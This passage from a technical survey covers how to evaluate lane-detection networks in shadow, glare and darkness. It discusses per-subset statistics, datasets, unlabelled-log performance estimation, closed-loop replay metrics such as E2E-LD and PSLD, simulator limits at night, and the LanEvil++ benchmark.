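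A 20-pixel tolerance is loose for steering. A network that places every point 20 pixels too far to the left still has a point accuracy of 100%. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that shift is a heading error of 20/1,000 = 0.02 radians, which moves a car sideways by half a metre every second at 90 km/h (see the first section). Sato and Chen object that nothing justifies the 20-pixel and 85% thresholds, and that both scores give a neighbouring lane's far line the same weight as the lines beside the car. They also found that high scores may not mean good driving (see the next section).

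A team should compute its chosen score separately for each lighting subset. If shadow images contain 2.7% of the lane lines, a 10-point drop on those images lowers the overall score by only about 0.3 points, which few people would notice.

### How many images a subset needs

CULane has 34,680 test images, but a single lighting subset can be far smaller. Pan and colleagues' text gives only the combined share of the eight difficult categories, 72.3%. Suppose that 2.7% of the test images show shadow, which makes n = 936 images, and that a detector scores 75% on them. F1 is not strictly a proportion, but treating it as the share of images that the detector handles correctly gives a reasonable estimate of its uncertainty. If the images were independent, the 95% interval would be

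75% ± 1.96 · √(0.75 · 0.25 / 936) = 75% ± 2.8 points

or about 72% to 78%. Counting lines instead of images would make the interval look narrower, but the lines in one image tend to succeed or fail together.

The images are not independent either. Pan and colleagues took 133,235 frames from about 55 hours of video, which is one frame every 1.5 seconds on average. A car that drives for half a minute along a row of trees therefore contributes about 20 images of much the same shadows. If images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), the set carries as much information as

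n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent images. With groups of 20, the interval widens as follows:

| Correlation within a group (ρ) | Equivalent independent images | 95% interval around 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 936 | ± 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 323 | ± 4.7 points |
| 0.3 | 140 | ± 7.2 points |
| 0.5 | 89 | ± 9.0 points |
| 1 | 47 | ± 12.4 points |

The values of ρ and m here are assumptions, but a team can avoid guessing them by bootstrapping. The team draws whole drives at random, with replacement, to make a set with as many drives as the original, computes F1 on it, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval. The method needs at least a few dozen drives. To compare two detectors, the team should bootstrap the difference between their scores on the same images. The interval for the difference is usually narrower because both detectors tend to fail on the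 same hard scenes.

The formula also helps a team plan how many images to label. An interval of ±3 points around 75% requires about 800 independent images. If ρ is 0.3, a team could label 20 frames from each of 268 stretches of road, or about 5,360 images. It would reach the same precision with 5 frames from each of 352 stretches, or about 1,760 images. Labelling therefore usually costs less when the team records many different shadows briefly rather than a few at length.

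### What public datasets offer

Gamerdinger and colleagues found more than 40 datasets for lane detection and reviewed the 20 that were public and properly documented. The table lists the ones most relevant to lighting and adds VPGNet, LanEvil, HG-Lane and DarkDriving.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Lighting | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CULane | 133,235, of which 34,680 for testing | Separate test subsets for night, shadow and dazzling light; about 20% of images are from night | One city; one category per image; no categories for the training images |
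| BDD100K | 100,000 | Various times of day, with rain, snow and fog | No shadow subset |
| OpenLane | 197,788 from 1,000 video segments | Tags for day, night, and dawn or dusk | No tag for shadow or glare |
| CurveLanes | 150,000 | Includes shaded roads and night | No separate lighting subsets; 90% of images show bends |
| ONCE-3DLanes | 213,111 | Day, night and tunnels | Only 8,000 test images for all conditions together |
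| VIL-100 | 10,000 | Night is one of ten scene types | Only 100 clips, of 100 frames each |
| VPGNet | 21,097 | 2,288 night images, of which 473 for testing | No shadow subset; not publicly available according to the review |
| LanEvil | 90,292 | Simulated shadows and reflections | Not publicly available according to the review |
| HG-Lane | 30,000 | 5,000 night and 5,000 dusk images | A generative model made the night and dusk images from daytime ones |
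| DarkDriving | None for lanes | Real day and night images of the same scenes | Labels are for object detection |

Only CULane has a separate subset of real shadow images, so most published evidence about shadow comes from a small part of one dataset from Beijing. More datasets have night subsets, but these can still be small. Even if VPGNet's 473 night test images were independent, a score of 75% on them would be uncertain by about 4 points either way.

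Newer datasets include generated images of conditions that driving logs lack. For *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to convert each of 5,000 normal CULane images into night, dusk, snow, rain and fog versions, keeping the lane lines in place so that the old labels still fit. This gives the same roads in different light, which real datasets rarely do. But the artificial night seems to be easier than the real one. A detector trained on these images scored 92% on generated night scenes and only 60% on 200 real night images they collected, though some of that gap may come from a change of camera or roads. The real images were still useful as a test. The same detector scored 22% on them when trained on the same amount of original CULane data, and the difference between 22% and 60% is far too large to be sampling error, even in such a small set.

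*DarkDriving* (2026) contains precisely aligned day and night pairs of real driving images, which its introduction calls extremely difficult to collect in moving traffic. If someone added lane labels, a team could measure the effect of darkness on real roads without changing the scene. Until then, a team that wants labeled pairs has to drive its own route twice.

### Estimating the score on unlabelled logs

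A fleet records far more driving than anyone can label, but performance estimation predicts a network's score on unlabelled images from the network's own outputs. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, applied this idea to lane detection, using the anchor-based detector CLRNet and the OpenLane dataset. They trained the detector on images from one condition, such as daytime, and then froze it. They then trained a second, smaller network to predict the detector's F1 score, using labelled daytime images that the detector had not seen in training. They ran both networks on images from other conditions, such as night, and used the labels there only to check the predictions.

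LanePerf makes its prediction in four steps:

1. The detector processes the image. LanePerf keeps the lines with a confidence of at least 0.4, after the removal of duplicates, together with the list of numbers (the feature vector) that the detector computed for each line.
2. A small network transforms each line's feature vector, and LanePerf averages the results. The average has the same length however many lines there are.
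3. CLIP, an image network that other researchers trained on a large collection of images, summarises the whole frame, including its light, weather and type of road.
4. Another small network takes in both summaries and outputs an estimated F1 score between 0 and 1.

When the detector finds no lines in a frame, it may have failed, or the road may have no lines there, as in the middle of a turn at a junction. LanePerf replaces the missing average with a default feature vector learned in training and uses the image summary to distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of a turn with no lines in either the labels or the detector's output. The simplest rival method estimated a score of zero, while LanePerf's estimate was closer to the true score.

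They compared LanePerf with five methods adapted from image classification:

- Average confidence takes the mean confidence of all output lines as the estimate.
- Difference of confidence adds a fixed correction, equal to the gap between the true F1 score and the average confidence on the daytime validation images.
- Average thresholded confidence finds a threshold such that the share of daytime lines above it equals the daytime F1 score. The share of night lines above the same threshold is then the estimate for night.
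- Fréchet distance measures how far the feature vectors have moved from those of the training images, and a straight-line fit converts this distance into an F1 score.
- The energy method computes a different measure of certainty from the detector's raw scores for "lane" and "not lane", before their conversion to probabilities, and also converts it with a straight-line fit.

The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate, in F1 points, over video segments of about 200 frames. The scene and weather rows are averages over several conditions, such as car parks or rain.

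| Change from the training images | LanePerf | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | Average thresholded confidence | Fréchet distance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | 11.3 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| Day to dawn or dusk | 11.8 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 23.9 |
| Type of scene | 12.8 | 13.2 | 20.7 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Weather | 10.8 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 21.0 | 15.9 | 21.7 |
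| All ten changes | 11.7 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 21.3 |

LanePerf was the most accurate overall, but plain average confidence did better at night. Wu and colleagues suggest that the image summary contains less useful information in the dark. Their finding that a version of LanePerf without the image summary did about as well as the full one for changes in the time of day fits this explanation.

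With errors this large, the estimates cannot establish whether a network is good enough at night. The detector's true F1 score was 63% by day, 61% at night and 56% at dawn or dusk, so the typical error for one segment was several times the difference between day and night. Pan and colleagues found a much larger gap of 24.5 points between normal and night scenes, but they used a different dataset and network. Averaging over many segments may cancel some of the error, but only if the estimates are not consistently too high or too low.

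The estimates are better at ranking. At night, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.81 for LanePerf and 0.79 for average confidence, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A team can run either method on its unlabelled night logs and send the segments with the lowest estimates to the annotators first. It should also label a random sample and compute the subset's score from that sample alone, because including segments chosen for their low estimates would make the network look worse than it is.

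Segments with shadows may be harder to rank by average confidence. A detector may mistake a guard rail's shadow for lane paint with high confidence, and the segment would then rank among those the detector handles well. Wu and colleagues could not test shadows separately because OpenLane has no shadow tag.

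## Measuring the steering error by replaying driving logs

A network can score well on a lighting subset and still steer badly in that light. If it places every lane point 20 pixels too far to one side, its point accuracy can still be 100%, as the previous section showed. With the example camera, that shift is a heading error of 0.02 radians (1.15 degrees), which would carry an uncorrected car 0.4 metres sideways every second at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

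Conversely, if a network places the left line 50 pixels too far left and the right line 50 pixels too far right, every point counts as wrong. But the midpoint is still correct, so the car stays in the middle of its lane.

The official TuSimple rule is even looser on slanted lines. According to *Lane2Seq* (2024), the tolerance is 20 pixels divided by the cosine of the line's angle. In the first section's example, that is about 40 pixels for the left line and 31 for the right, so a uniform shift of 30 pixels, or 1.7 degrees of heading, would pass too. Zhang and colleagues still used the 20-pixel and 85% thresholds in 2026.

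*LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) proposed a safety metric for lane detection instead. By its criterion, an F1 score of about 0.6 with a lateral deviation of about 0.30 metres was still safe. The safety metric and F1 could rank scenes in opposite orders.

How far the car strays also depends on the controller. Suppose it steers towards the estimated lane centre 20 metres ahead. The 20-pixel shift moves that point 0.4 metres to one side, so on a straight road the car settles 0.4 metres from the centre instead of drifting further. To capture this, a team needs a closed-loop test, in which the network's output steers the car and so changes the images that follow. An open-loop test misses the effect because the network processes recorded images, which its output cannot change.

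A network with a lower open-loop error can even be worse at driving. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018), argues that mean steering error is not a valid way to compare networks, because it ignores how errors accumulate. A network trained only on images from good human driving may have the lower mean error and still fail to drive a real car, because it has never learned to recover from a bad position. *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, by Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma, reports that the network with the lowest open-loop error passed only 5 of 24 lane-centring tests.

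### Re-projecting recorded frames

A driving log shows the road only from where the human drove. For a closed-loop test, the simulator has to work out what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. The simplest method, re-projection, treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. If the simulated car is d metres to the right of the recorded one, a road point y pixels below the horizon moves to the left by

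shift = d·y / h

With d = 0.5 metres and the example camera, the row 120 pixels below the horizon moves 50 pixels, the row 40 pixels below the horizon moves 17, and the horizon stays still. A small turn of θ radians moves the whole image sideways by about f·θ pixels, or 17 pixels per degree for this camera. On a flat road, lane markings come out almost correctly, but cars, poles and trees appear to lean.

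Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built such a simulator at NVIDIA for a network that output steering commands directly. They marked the lane centre in each frame by hand. The network steered from a re-projected frame, a model of the car's motion calculated its new position, and the simulator re-projected the next frame to match. Whenever the car was more than a metre from the centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention. Assuming that a real intervention would take six seconds, they calculated

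autonomy = (1 − interventions · 6 s / driving time) · 100%

Their test drives covered about 100 miles in varied light and weather, but they published no separate results for night or shadow.

Toromanoff and colleagues ran two bicycle models, one following the human driver's recorded steering and the other following the network's. The difference between the models' positions determined how far to shift the image. This method doesn't require the position of the lane centre, but it measures the distance from the human's path, which may not be in the middle of the lane.

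Their results also show how summary figures can mislead. One network reached 99.5% autonomy in cities and 97.2% on highways and country roads. These percentages are close, but they correspond to 3 interventions in 56 minutes in cities and about 11 in 39 minutes on the other roads. Average distance from the human's path was an even worse measure. A baseline that only drove straight ahead had just 8% autonomy in cities, yet its average distance was 36 centimetres, against 16 for the network. The average stayed low because the simulator kept putting the car back on the path.

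The network drove a real car worse than expected because the car's camera was calibrated differently from the one used for training. Replaying logs with the original calibration could not have revealed this.

### End-to-End Lateral Deviation and its single-frame substitute

Sato and Chen applied re-projection to lane-line detectors and defined a metric in metres, the End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD). It is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre while the detector steers:

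E2E-LD = max |p_t − c_t|, for t up to T_E

Here p_t is the car's sideways position at frame t, c_t is the position of the lane centre beside it, and T_E is the length of the test, which they set to 20 frames, or one second. Each cycle of the simulation has five steps:

1. The detector finds the left and right lane lines in the current frame.
2. The software projects both lines onto a top-down view and averages them to get the desired path.
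3. The controller from openpilot 0.6.6 chooses a steering angle. It uses model predictive control, which means that it predicts the car's motion over a short period and picks the steering that follows the path best.
4. A bicycle model moves the car. The speed comes from the recorded drive.
5. The simulator re-projects the next recorded frame to the car's new position.

With heading ψ, front-wheel angle δ, speed v, wheelbase L and time step Δt, a simple form of the bicycle model is

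new heading = ψ + (v·Δt / L)·tan δ
new sideways position = p + v·Δt·sin ψ

In these equations, Sato and Chen used a wheelbase of 2.65 metres, that of a 2017 Toyota RAV4, and a time step of 0.05 seconds. If the front wheels point 0.25 degrees too far to one side for a single step at 20 metres per second, the heading changes by less than 0.1 degrees, and half a second later the car is about 1.5 centimetres off. If the error persists, the deviation grows with the square of the time, reaching 0.33 metres after one second and 1.3 metres after two.

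E2E-LD is slow to compute, because each frame depends on what the detector did in the previous ones. Sato and Chen therefore proposed a substitute that needs only one image, the Per-frame Simulated Lateral Deviation (PSLD). The detector steers for one frame, and from then on the controller follows the true lane centre, so the simulation needs no more images. With p̃_t as the car's position in this shorter simulation,

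PSLD = (1/T_p) · max |p̃_t − c_t|, for t from 1 to T_p

This metric measures how far one frame's output would steer the car off course before correct steering brought it back. It matched E2E-LD best with T_p = 10 frames in ordinary scenes and T_p = 5 frames in attacked ones.

No dataset at the time had both lane labels and the driving data that such a simulation needs, so Sato and Chen created *comma2k19-LD*. It contains 100 one-second clips at 20 frames per second, taken at random from parts of comma's *comma2k19* recordings where the car was travelling faster than 48 km/h. Annotators marked the left and right lane lines in all 2,000 frames. For the true lane centre, Sato and Chen used the human driver's path, smoothed by the controller and the bicycle model. If the driver kept 0.2 metres to one side of the centre, a perfect detector would appear to be off by 0.2 metres. They acknowledge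 that a measured lane centre would be better for detecting small differences.

### Whether image scores predict the deviation

Sato and Chen tested four lane-line detectors trained on TuSimple, each with a different form of output. SCNN uses pixel segmentation, UltraFast uses row-wise classification, PolyLaneNet uses parametric curves, and LaneATT uses anchors. The table shows the results in ordinary scenes. Its last three columns give the correlation with E2E-LD, calculated separately for each detector.

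| Detector | Point accuracy | F1 | E2E-LD | Correlation: point accuracy | Correlation: F1 | Correlation: PSLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 m | −0.65 | −0.60 | 0.93 |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 m | −0.58 | −0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 m | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.49 |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 m | −0.57 | −0.58 | 0.38 |

They mistake the negative correlations for a failure of the image scores, and suggest that recent gains in those scores may even have made driving worse. A score that predicts driving well should correlate negatively with the deviation, because a higher score is better and a larger deviation is worse.

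The claim could be true only if Sato and Chen had reversed the sign of the deviation before calculating the correlations, and their other results rule that out. PSLD is an error in metres, so it should rise with the deviation, and it does. The appendix also tests another error, the distance between detected and true lines in a top-down view, and its correlations are positive too. There is no mention of a reversal in the documentation for their published code.

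The absolute correlations in ordinary scenes averaged 0.60 for point accuracy, 0.58 for F1 and 0.59 for PSLD. The image scores had stronger correlations than PSLD for three of the four detectors. The top-down distance had weaker correlations, at 0.41 or less, probably because distant points have large errors but little influence on steering.

Part of the criticism still holds, because detectors with very different F1 scores steered about equally well. F1 ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, while the deviation stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 metres. Even PolyLaneNet, which had by far the lowest F1, steered about as well as the rest. However, many errors cannot push a car far in one second, so the narrow range may partly reflect the length of the clips.

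The image scores agreed better with the deviation in a second experiment, reported in the appendix. Sato and Chen trained the four detectors further on 100 other clips from *comma2k19*. PolyLaneNet's F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.86 and its deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.13 metres. LaneATT's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.85 and its deviation fell from 0.21 to 0.14 metres. The other two barely changed on either measure. With only four detectors this is weak evidence, but it suggests that F1 is more useful for comparing versions of one network than for choosing between different networks.

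Point accuracy and F1 were much worse indicators of the deviation under attack. Sato and Chen simulated a patch on the road, 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long, with a pattern designed to pull the detected lines to one side. With the patch, the two scores' correlations with the deviation were between −0.28 and 0.08, and most were not statistically significant. PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 of the four networks, 0.13, and the smallest deviation, 0.38 metres. LaneATT had almost the same F1, 0.14, but nearly twice the deviation, 0.72 metres.

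PSLD had correlations of at least 0.93 in these scenes, but that figure probably overstates how well it predicts deviation. PSLD was calculated from frames re-projected to the car's path under attack, so it already included some of the deviation it was supposed to predict. Producing those frames also requires the slow simulation that PSLD is meant to replace.

Like the patch, a shadow that a network mistakes for a lane line moves the detected line consistently to one side, so image scores may be a poor guide to steering in shadow as well. These experiments can't confirm this, because Sato and Chen did not sort their clips by light or report separate results for dark ones. All four detectors also processed each frame separately, whereas openpilot's own network used information from the previous frame, which might help it track the lane line through a short shadow.

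### What re-projection does to light

Re-projection handles the shadows of fixed objects well. On flat ground, a fence's shadow lies on the road surface like paint, so it stays in the right place when the viewpoint moves. The exception is the recording car's own shadow, which falls on the road ahead when the sun is low behind the car. This shadow should move with the simulated car, but re-projection leaves it where it was.

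Headlights cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the simulated car points 2 degrees to the right of the recorded one, its beam should move 1 metre to the right at a distance of 30 metres. But in the re-projected frame, the pool of light stays where the recorded car cast it, usually along the middle of the lane. This helps the network because the lane lines remain lit even when the car points away from them, and because the network can use the pool of light to locate the lane. A night replay therefore probably underestimates how far the car would stray.

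Reflections on a wet road also depend on the viewpoint, so re-projection puts them in the wrong place. Re-projection can also make a night frame less noisy than the original, because most software averages neighbouring pixels to shift an image by a fraction of a pixel. Averaging two pixels equally cuts independent noise by about 30%.

Goff and colleagues, whose simulator also used re-projection, list lighting errors at night among its limits. They kept the simulated car within about 4 metres of the recorded path. They also warn that a network trained in such a simulator can learn to exploit the distortions. The distortions grow with distance from the recorded path, so they can reveal the car's position even when the lane lines are invisible. A team should therefore not test a network only in the simulator used to train it.

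### Reconstructed and learned log simulators

Newer simulators reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions instead of assuming flat ground. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recording. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turned a research car's recording of a public street into a closed-loop simulation and compared it with the real drive. The test is of limited use for lane detection because the road had no markings.

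Reconstructions get worse away from the recorded path, because the camera never saw the scene from there. *AETHER* (2026) therefore uses perception to calibrate a trust region around the recorded drive. Lane-centring tests rarely need to go far from the path, since a deviation of one metre already counts as a failure.

Night scenes are harder to reconstruct. In *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods blurred cars at night and failed to reproduce the effect of headlights on the road. Their method separates each surface's colour and roughness from the light that falls on it. On 22 night scenes from two datasets, it reproduced recorded images more accurately than the earlier methods. But they tested it on every eighth frame of the same drives, so all the test views lay on the recorded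 path. The model estimates general lighting from the time and the camera, and has no headlamp that turns with the simulated car, so it may have the same headlight problem as re-projection.

A learned world model instead uses a neural network to generate the next frames from previous frames and the car's motion. comma has moved to this approach in stages. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company had trained its driving networks in a classical simulator since 2021, and this release was the first trained fully in a learned one.

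Such a model could in principle move the headlights correctly, because it was trained on real recordings of how they move. But the generated road must also match the car's commanded position, and Goff and colleagues found that their world model rendered sideways shifts as smaller than commanded. If the car is 0.5 metres off-centre on the simulator's map and the image shows 0.3, the network will correct for 0.3, and part of the error measured on the map will come from the simulator.

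*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model whose inputs include a map-based drawing of the lane lines and other traffic, and a text prompt that sets the weather, lighting and time of day. An existing lane detector scored an F1 of 0.83 on the generated frames, measured against the map. Without the same detector's score on real frames, it is unclear how much of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from the generated images.

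NVIDIA's researchers ran four driving systems through 501 recorded scenes, once with this model and once with a Gaussian reconstruction. The systems ranked in the same order by collisions and road departures in both simulators. The two simulators were similarly realistic near the recorded path, but the reconstruction deteriorated much faster farther from it. Waymo (2026) also reports that reconstructions break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, and uses a learned model to simulate new routes.

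Neither finding shows that world models are accurate enough for lane centring at night. The NVIDIA comparison did not report separate results for darkness or measure lateral offset. Its driving systems planned only once every 533 milliseconds, to match the rate at which the model produced groups of frames. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10.7 metres between plans, compared with 1 metre per cycle in Sato and Chen's simulation. For measuring deviations of less than a metre, re-projection or reconstruction is currently the better choice, as long as the team checks the night frames separately.

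### A replay protocol for lighting subsets

The following procedure combines these methods with the test sets from the previous section. It also works for a network that outputs a path or a curvature instead of lane lines.

1. Choose clips of 10 to 20 seconds from drives that the network has not trained on. Include a few seconds of road before each shadow or tunnel, so that the simulated car has time to settle. Pair each clip with one of the same stretch in good light.
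2. Determine the lane centre from labelled lines in the daytime clip or from a precise map. The human driver's path is not accurate enough for differences of 10 or 20 centimetres.
3. Measure the simulator's own error. First let the controller follow the true lane centre without the network, and note how far the car strays. Then render daytime frames with known shifts of 0.25 and 0.5 metres, and check that the lane lines move by the right number of pixels.
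4. Run the network with the finished car's controller, frame rate and steering delay. Start each clip once in the middle of the lane and once 0.3 metres to either side, because a network may hold the centre in the dark but fail to return to it.
5. Record the largest deviation, the average offset with its sign, and the time that any part of the car spends over a line. Stop the clip when the car is a metre from the centre and count it as a failure. Putting the car back and continuing would lower the average.
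6. Subtract the good-light result from the bad-light result for each pair of clips, and bootstrap the differences over whole drives.
7. Check the headlight problem on a closed road at night. Drive once in the middle of the lane and once half a metre to the side, then re-project the first recording to match the second. If the network's estimates differ between the real and the re-projected frames, the night results are unreliable by at least that much.

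The number of clips limits what a test with no line contacts can show. If the car touches no line in n independent clips, the true contact rate is below about 3/n per clip with 95% confidence. For 300 clips of 15 seconds each, this limit is about 1% per clip, so the car could still touch a line once every 25 minutes on average when driving in such light.

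## Testing under controlled light in simulation

A replayed log shows a road only in the light at the time of recording. To test the same road at another time of day, a team needs a simulator that renders each camera image from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The team can then lower the sun by five degrees, for example, without changing the road, the traffic or the car. If the model includes headlamps, their beams also turn with the simulated car, an effect that re-projecting recorded images cannot reproduce.

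Changing only the light makes small effects easier to measure. Suppose a detector's F1 score varies between stretches of road with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a team tests 50 stretches in even light and 50 different ones in shadow. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean F1 is ±1.96 · 20 · √(2/50), or ±7.8 points. If the team instead tests the same 50 stretches in both kinds of light, and the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, the interval is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) and narrows to ±3.5 points.

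The drawback is that every image is artificial, so the team also has to find out whether its results hold on real roads.

### What LanEvil++ varies

Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark *LanEvil++* in July 2026 as the successor to *LanEvil* (2024). They built 94 scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and added 14 kinds of disturbance. Seven don't involve light: cracks, road repairs, tyre marks, guard rails, pedestrians, bicycles and other vehicles. Four are shadows cast by streetlights, fences, rails and wires, and three are reflections from the sun, streetlights and vehicles. To create the shadows, Zhang and colleagues set the intensity and angle of the light source, and the simulator calculated where the shadows fell.

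Each kind of disturbance has an undisturbed scene and one to ten altered versions of it, with five levels of severity. The simulated car follows a fixed route through each scene while its camera records 50 to 300 consecutive frames. The test set has 2,051 undisturbed and 6,441 disturbed images for shadows, and 4,600 undisturbed and 17,000 disturbed images for reflections. Another 40,000 undisturbed images are for training.

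None of the 14 disturbances is plain darkness. LanEvil++ therefore can't show how much accuracy a detector loses at night on a dry, unlit road, which is probably the most common kind of bad light.

### How far the scores fall

Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane-line detectors on the undisturbed images and tested each on images with and without the disturbances. The table shows the average drops across the seven detectors, in percentage points.

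| Disturbance | Drop in point accuracy | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 7.20 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | 6.95 | 13.4 |
| Traffic obstruction | 2.96 | 7.2 |
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.9 |
| Overall average | 5.27 | 10.49 |

Shadow and reflection are about equally harmful in this test, and both are far worse than cracks or traffic. The paper calls shadow the most disruptive disturbance, which is true by point accuracy, but reflection is worse by F1. Shadow's lead in point accuracy also depends on a single detector, BezierLaneNet, which lost 9.54 points to shadow and 5.87 to reflection. Five of the other six detectors lost more to reflection. The images come from only 94 scenes, and consecutive frames look much alike, so a gap of a quarter of a point means little.

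Severity matters much more than the choice between the two. At the lowest level, the average drop was 2.51 points in accuracy and 6.94 in F1, and at the highest it was 19.07 and 33.89. If the five levels had equal weight, and each reduced accuracy by at least as much as the lowest, the average drop in accuracy would be at least (4 · 2.51 + 19.07)/5 = 5.8 points. The published average is 5.27, so the most severe level must have less than a fifth of the weight. The same reasoning with the F1 figures limits its share to about 13%. Teams should therefore report each level separately, because the average alone understates the effect of a severe shadow.

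Disturbances can also occur together. In a small experiment with 100 images per combination, shadow and reflection together lowered the point accuracy of one detector, GANet, from 82.6% to 73.4%. This drop of 9.2 percentage points is slightly smaller than GANet's average drops from shadow alone (9.6) and reflection alone (10.0). The scenes were different, so the comparison is rough, but the combined drop was well below the sum of the separate drops.

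Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language models on written questions about driving scenes. Shadow lowered the quality of their answers by 0.56 points on average, less than any other disturbance did. A model can describe a road correctly without knowing the car's offset to within 20 centimetres, so this result does not show that such models locate the lane well in shadow.

### Closed-loop runs and model cars

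To see whether the disturbances affect steering, Zhang and colleagues connected openpilot to CARLA. They chose eight cases, two from each category, and repeated each five times. The simulated car started 5 to 10 metres before the disturbance, with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). A run counted as a failure if the car strayed more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

This limit is strict because it equals the room on each side of a 2.13-metre-wide car in a 2.7-metre lane, whereas the car in the earlier examples had 0.85 metres on each side. At 72 km/h the car covers 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, so an uncorrected heading error of a third of a degree is enough to fail.

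Zhang and colleagues highlight that openpilot exceeded the limit in 92.31% of frames in their road-damage tests. They give no figure for shadow, and say only that failures became more frequent as the drive went on, for every kind of disturbance. They also don't give openpilot's failure rate in the undisturbed scenes, so even the road-damage figure is hard to interpret. At full speed, a car that starts 10 metres before the disturbance has half a second to settle, so some of the deviation may come from the start itself. They also treat openpilot as a system based on lane detection, although it now steers by a predicted path. It is still unclear how far shadows push openpilot off course in simulation.

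The test of LMDrive, a system that drives with a vision-language model, does have a control. LMDrive failed by the same criterion 77.5% of the time with disturbances and 11.25% without. In one case, bright strips of light between the shadows of a railing led the car into the roadside. But only two of the eight cases involved shadow, and the published failure rate covers all eight.

A wrong lane estimate can also make a car stop rather than drift. *LanEvil* includes a similar test of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which stops the car when its lane estimate puts a line in the car's path. It stopped the car in six of eight cases. On a motorway, an unnecessary stop could be as dangerous as leaving the lane.

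Zhang and colleagues then tested physical model cars on a tabletop road, using overhead lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A small two-wheeled robot steered by the lane-line detector LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs (80%) without disturbances and 9 of 40 (22.5%) with them, a difference far too large to be chance. However, the results pool runs with shadows and runs with road damage, and the robot's controller was very crude. Every half second it chose between turning left, turning right and going straight, so a small error in the lane centre could trigger a full turn. A car with a continuous controller would respond more gently.

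### Whether the results hold on real roads

Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between their simulated images and real ones as comparatively small. They tested this with the LaneATT detector, trained on each of three real datasets. The table shows its F1 scores in percent, and the last column gives the scores after further training on the undisturbed simulated images.

| Trained on | Real test images from the same dataset | LanEvil++ test images | LanEvil++ test images after further training |
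|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 48.34 | 62.92 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 55.98 | 68.41 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 58.26 | 66.95 |

Scores dropped sharply on the simulated images, by 20.7 points for the detector trained on CULane and by 48 and 35 for the other two. The small changes that Zhang and colleagues cite are the losses of 0.5 to 1.4 points on the *real* test images after the further training. These losses show that the detector kept most of its accuracy on real roads, but they don't measure how similar the simulated and real images are.

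The fall reflects both the artificial look of the images and the disturbances that most of the LanEvil++ test images contain. Further training on undisturbed simulated images recovered 12.4 of the 20.7 points for the CULane detector, so at least that much probably came from unfamiliar roads, rendering or labels. The disturbances might account for most of the other 8.3 points. They affect 72% of the test images and lower F1 on those images by an average of 10.49 points, which would be about 7.5 points over the whole set.

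The gap looks much smaller in the opposite direction. LaneATT trained only on simulated images scored 69.32% on CULane, 7.4 points below the version trained on CULane. This is surprisingly good, because Li and colleagues' detector, trained on real American highways, scored only 50.0% even on CULane's normal scenes.

The scores within LanEvil++ are also hard to reconcile. A smaller version of LaneATT, trained on the simulated images, averaged 53.8% on undisturbed simulated scenes. The CULane detector, which was not trained on simulated images, scored higher, at 55.98%, on a test set full of disturbances. The two experiments may have used different scoring rules. Until someone repeats them, absolute scores on LanEvil++ are a poor guide to performance on real roads.

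The simulation's ranking of the disturbances is more trustworthy than the size of the drops it measured. For *LanEvil*, researchers also drove the same real routes repeatedly at different times and in different weather, then selected 1,400 images with disturbances and matching ones without. LaneATT, trained on TuSimple, lost 13.55 points of accuracy to shadow, 12.84 to reflection, 8.61 to traffic obstruction and 7.48 to road damage. The order matches the simulation, but the drop for shadow is almost twice the simulated average, so a simulated drop may underestimate the real one. Part of the difference may come from the training images, since the simulated test used detectors trained on the same simulated roads.

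A hundred people rated the naturalness of simulated images at 3.89 out of 5 and real ones at 3.98. These ratings are weak evidence that a network would treat the two alike, because it may respond to differences in texture or noise that people do not notice.

### Searching for the light that causes failure

A fixed set of simulated scenes can miss the lighting that is hardest for the network. For example, the guard rail from the second section is 0.75 metres high and stands beside a road that runs north to south at 45 degrees north. Suppose the network is most likely to mistake the edge of the rail's shadow for a lane line when that edge lies 3.0 to 3.5 metres from the rail. On an equinox, this happens while the sun is between about 12 and 14 degrees above the horizon, which lasts roughly 11 minutes. A test that simulates the light only at each full hour would probably miss this period.

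*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a software toolkit that can search for such moments. Users describe the possible scenes, for instance by giving a range for the time of day, and write the safety requirement as a formula. The toolkit picks a scene, runs the simulator and computes how close the system came to violating the requirement. It can use that result to pick the next scene.

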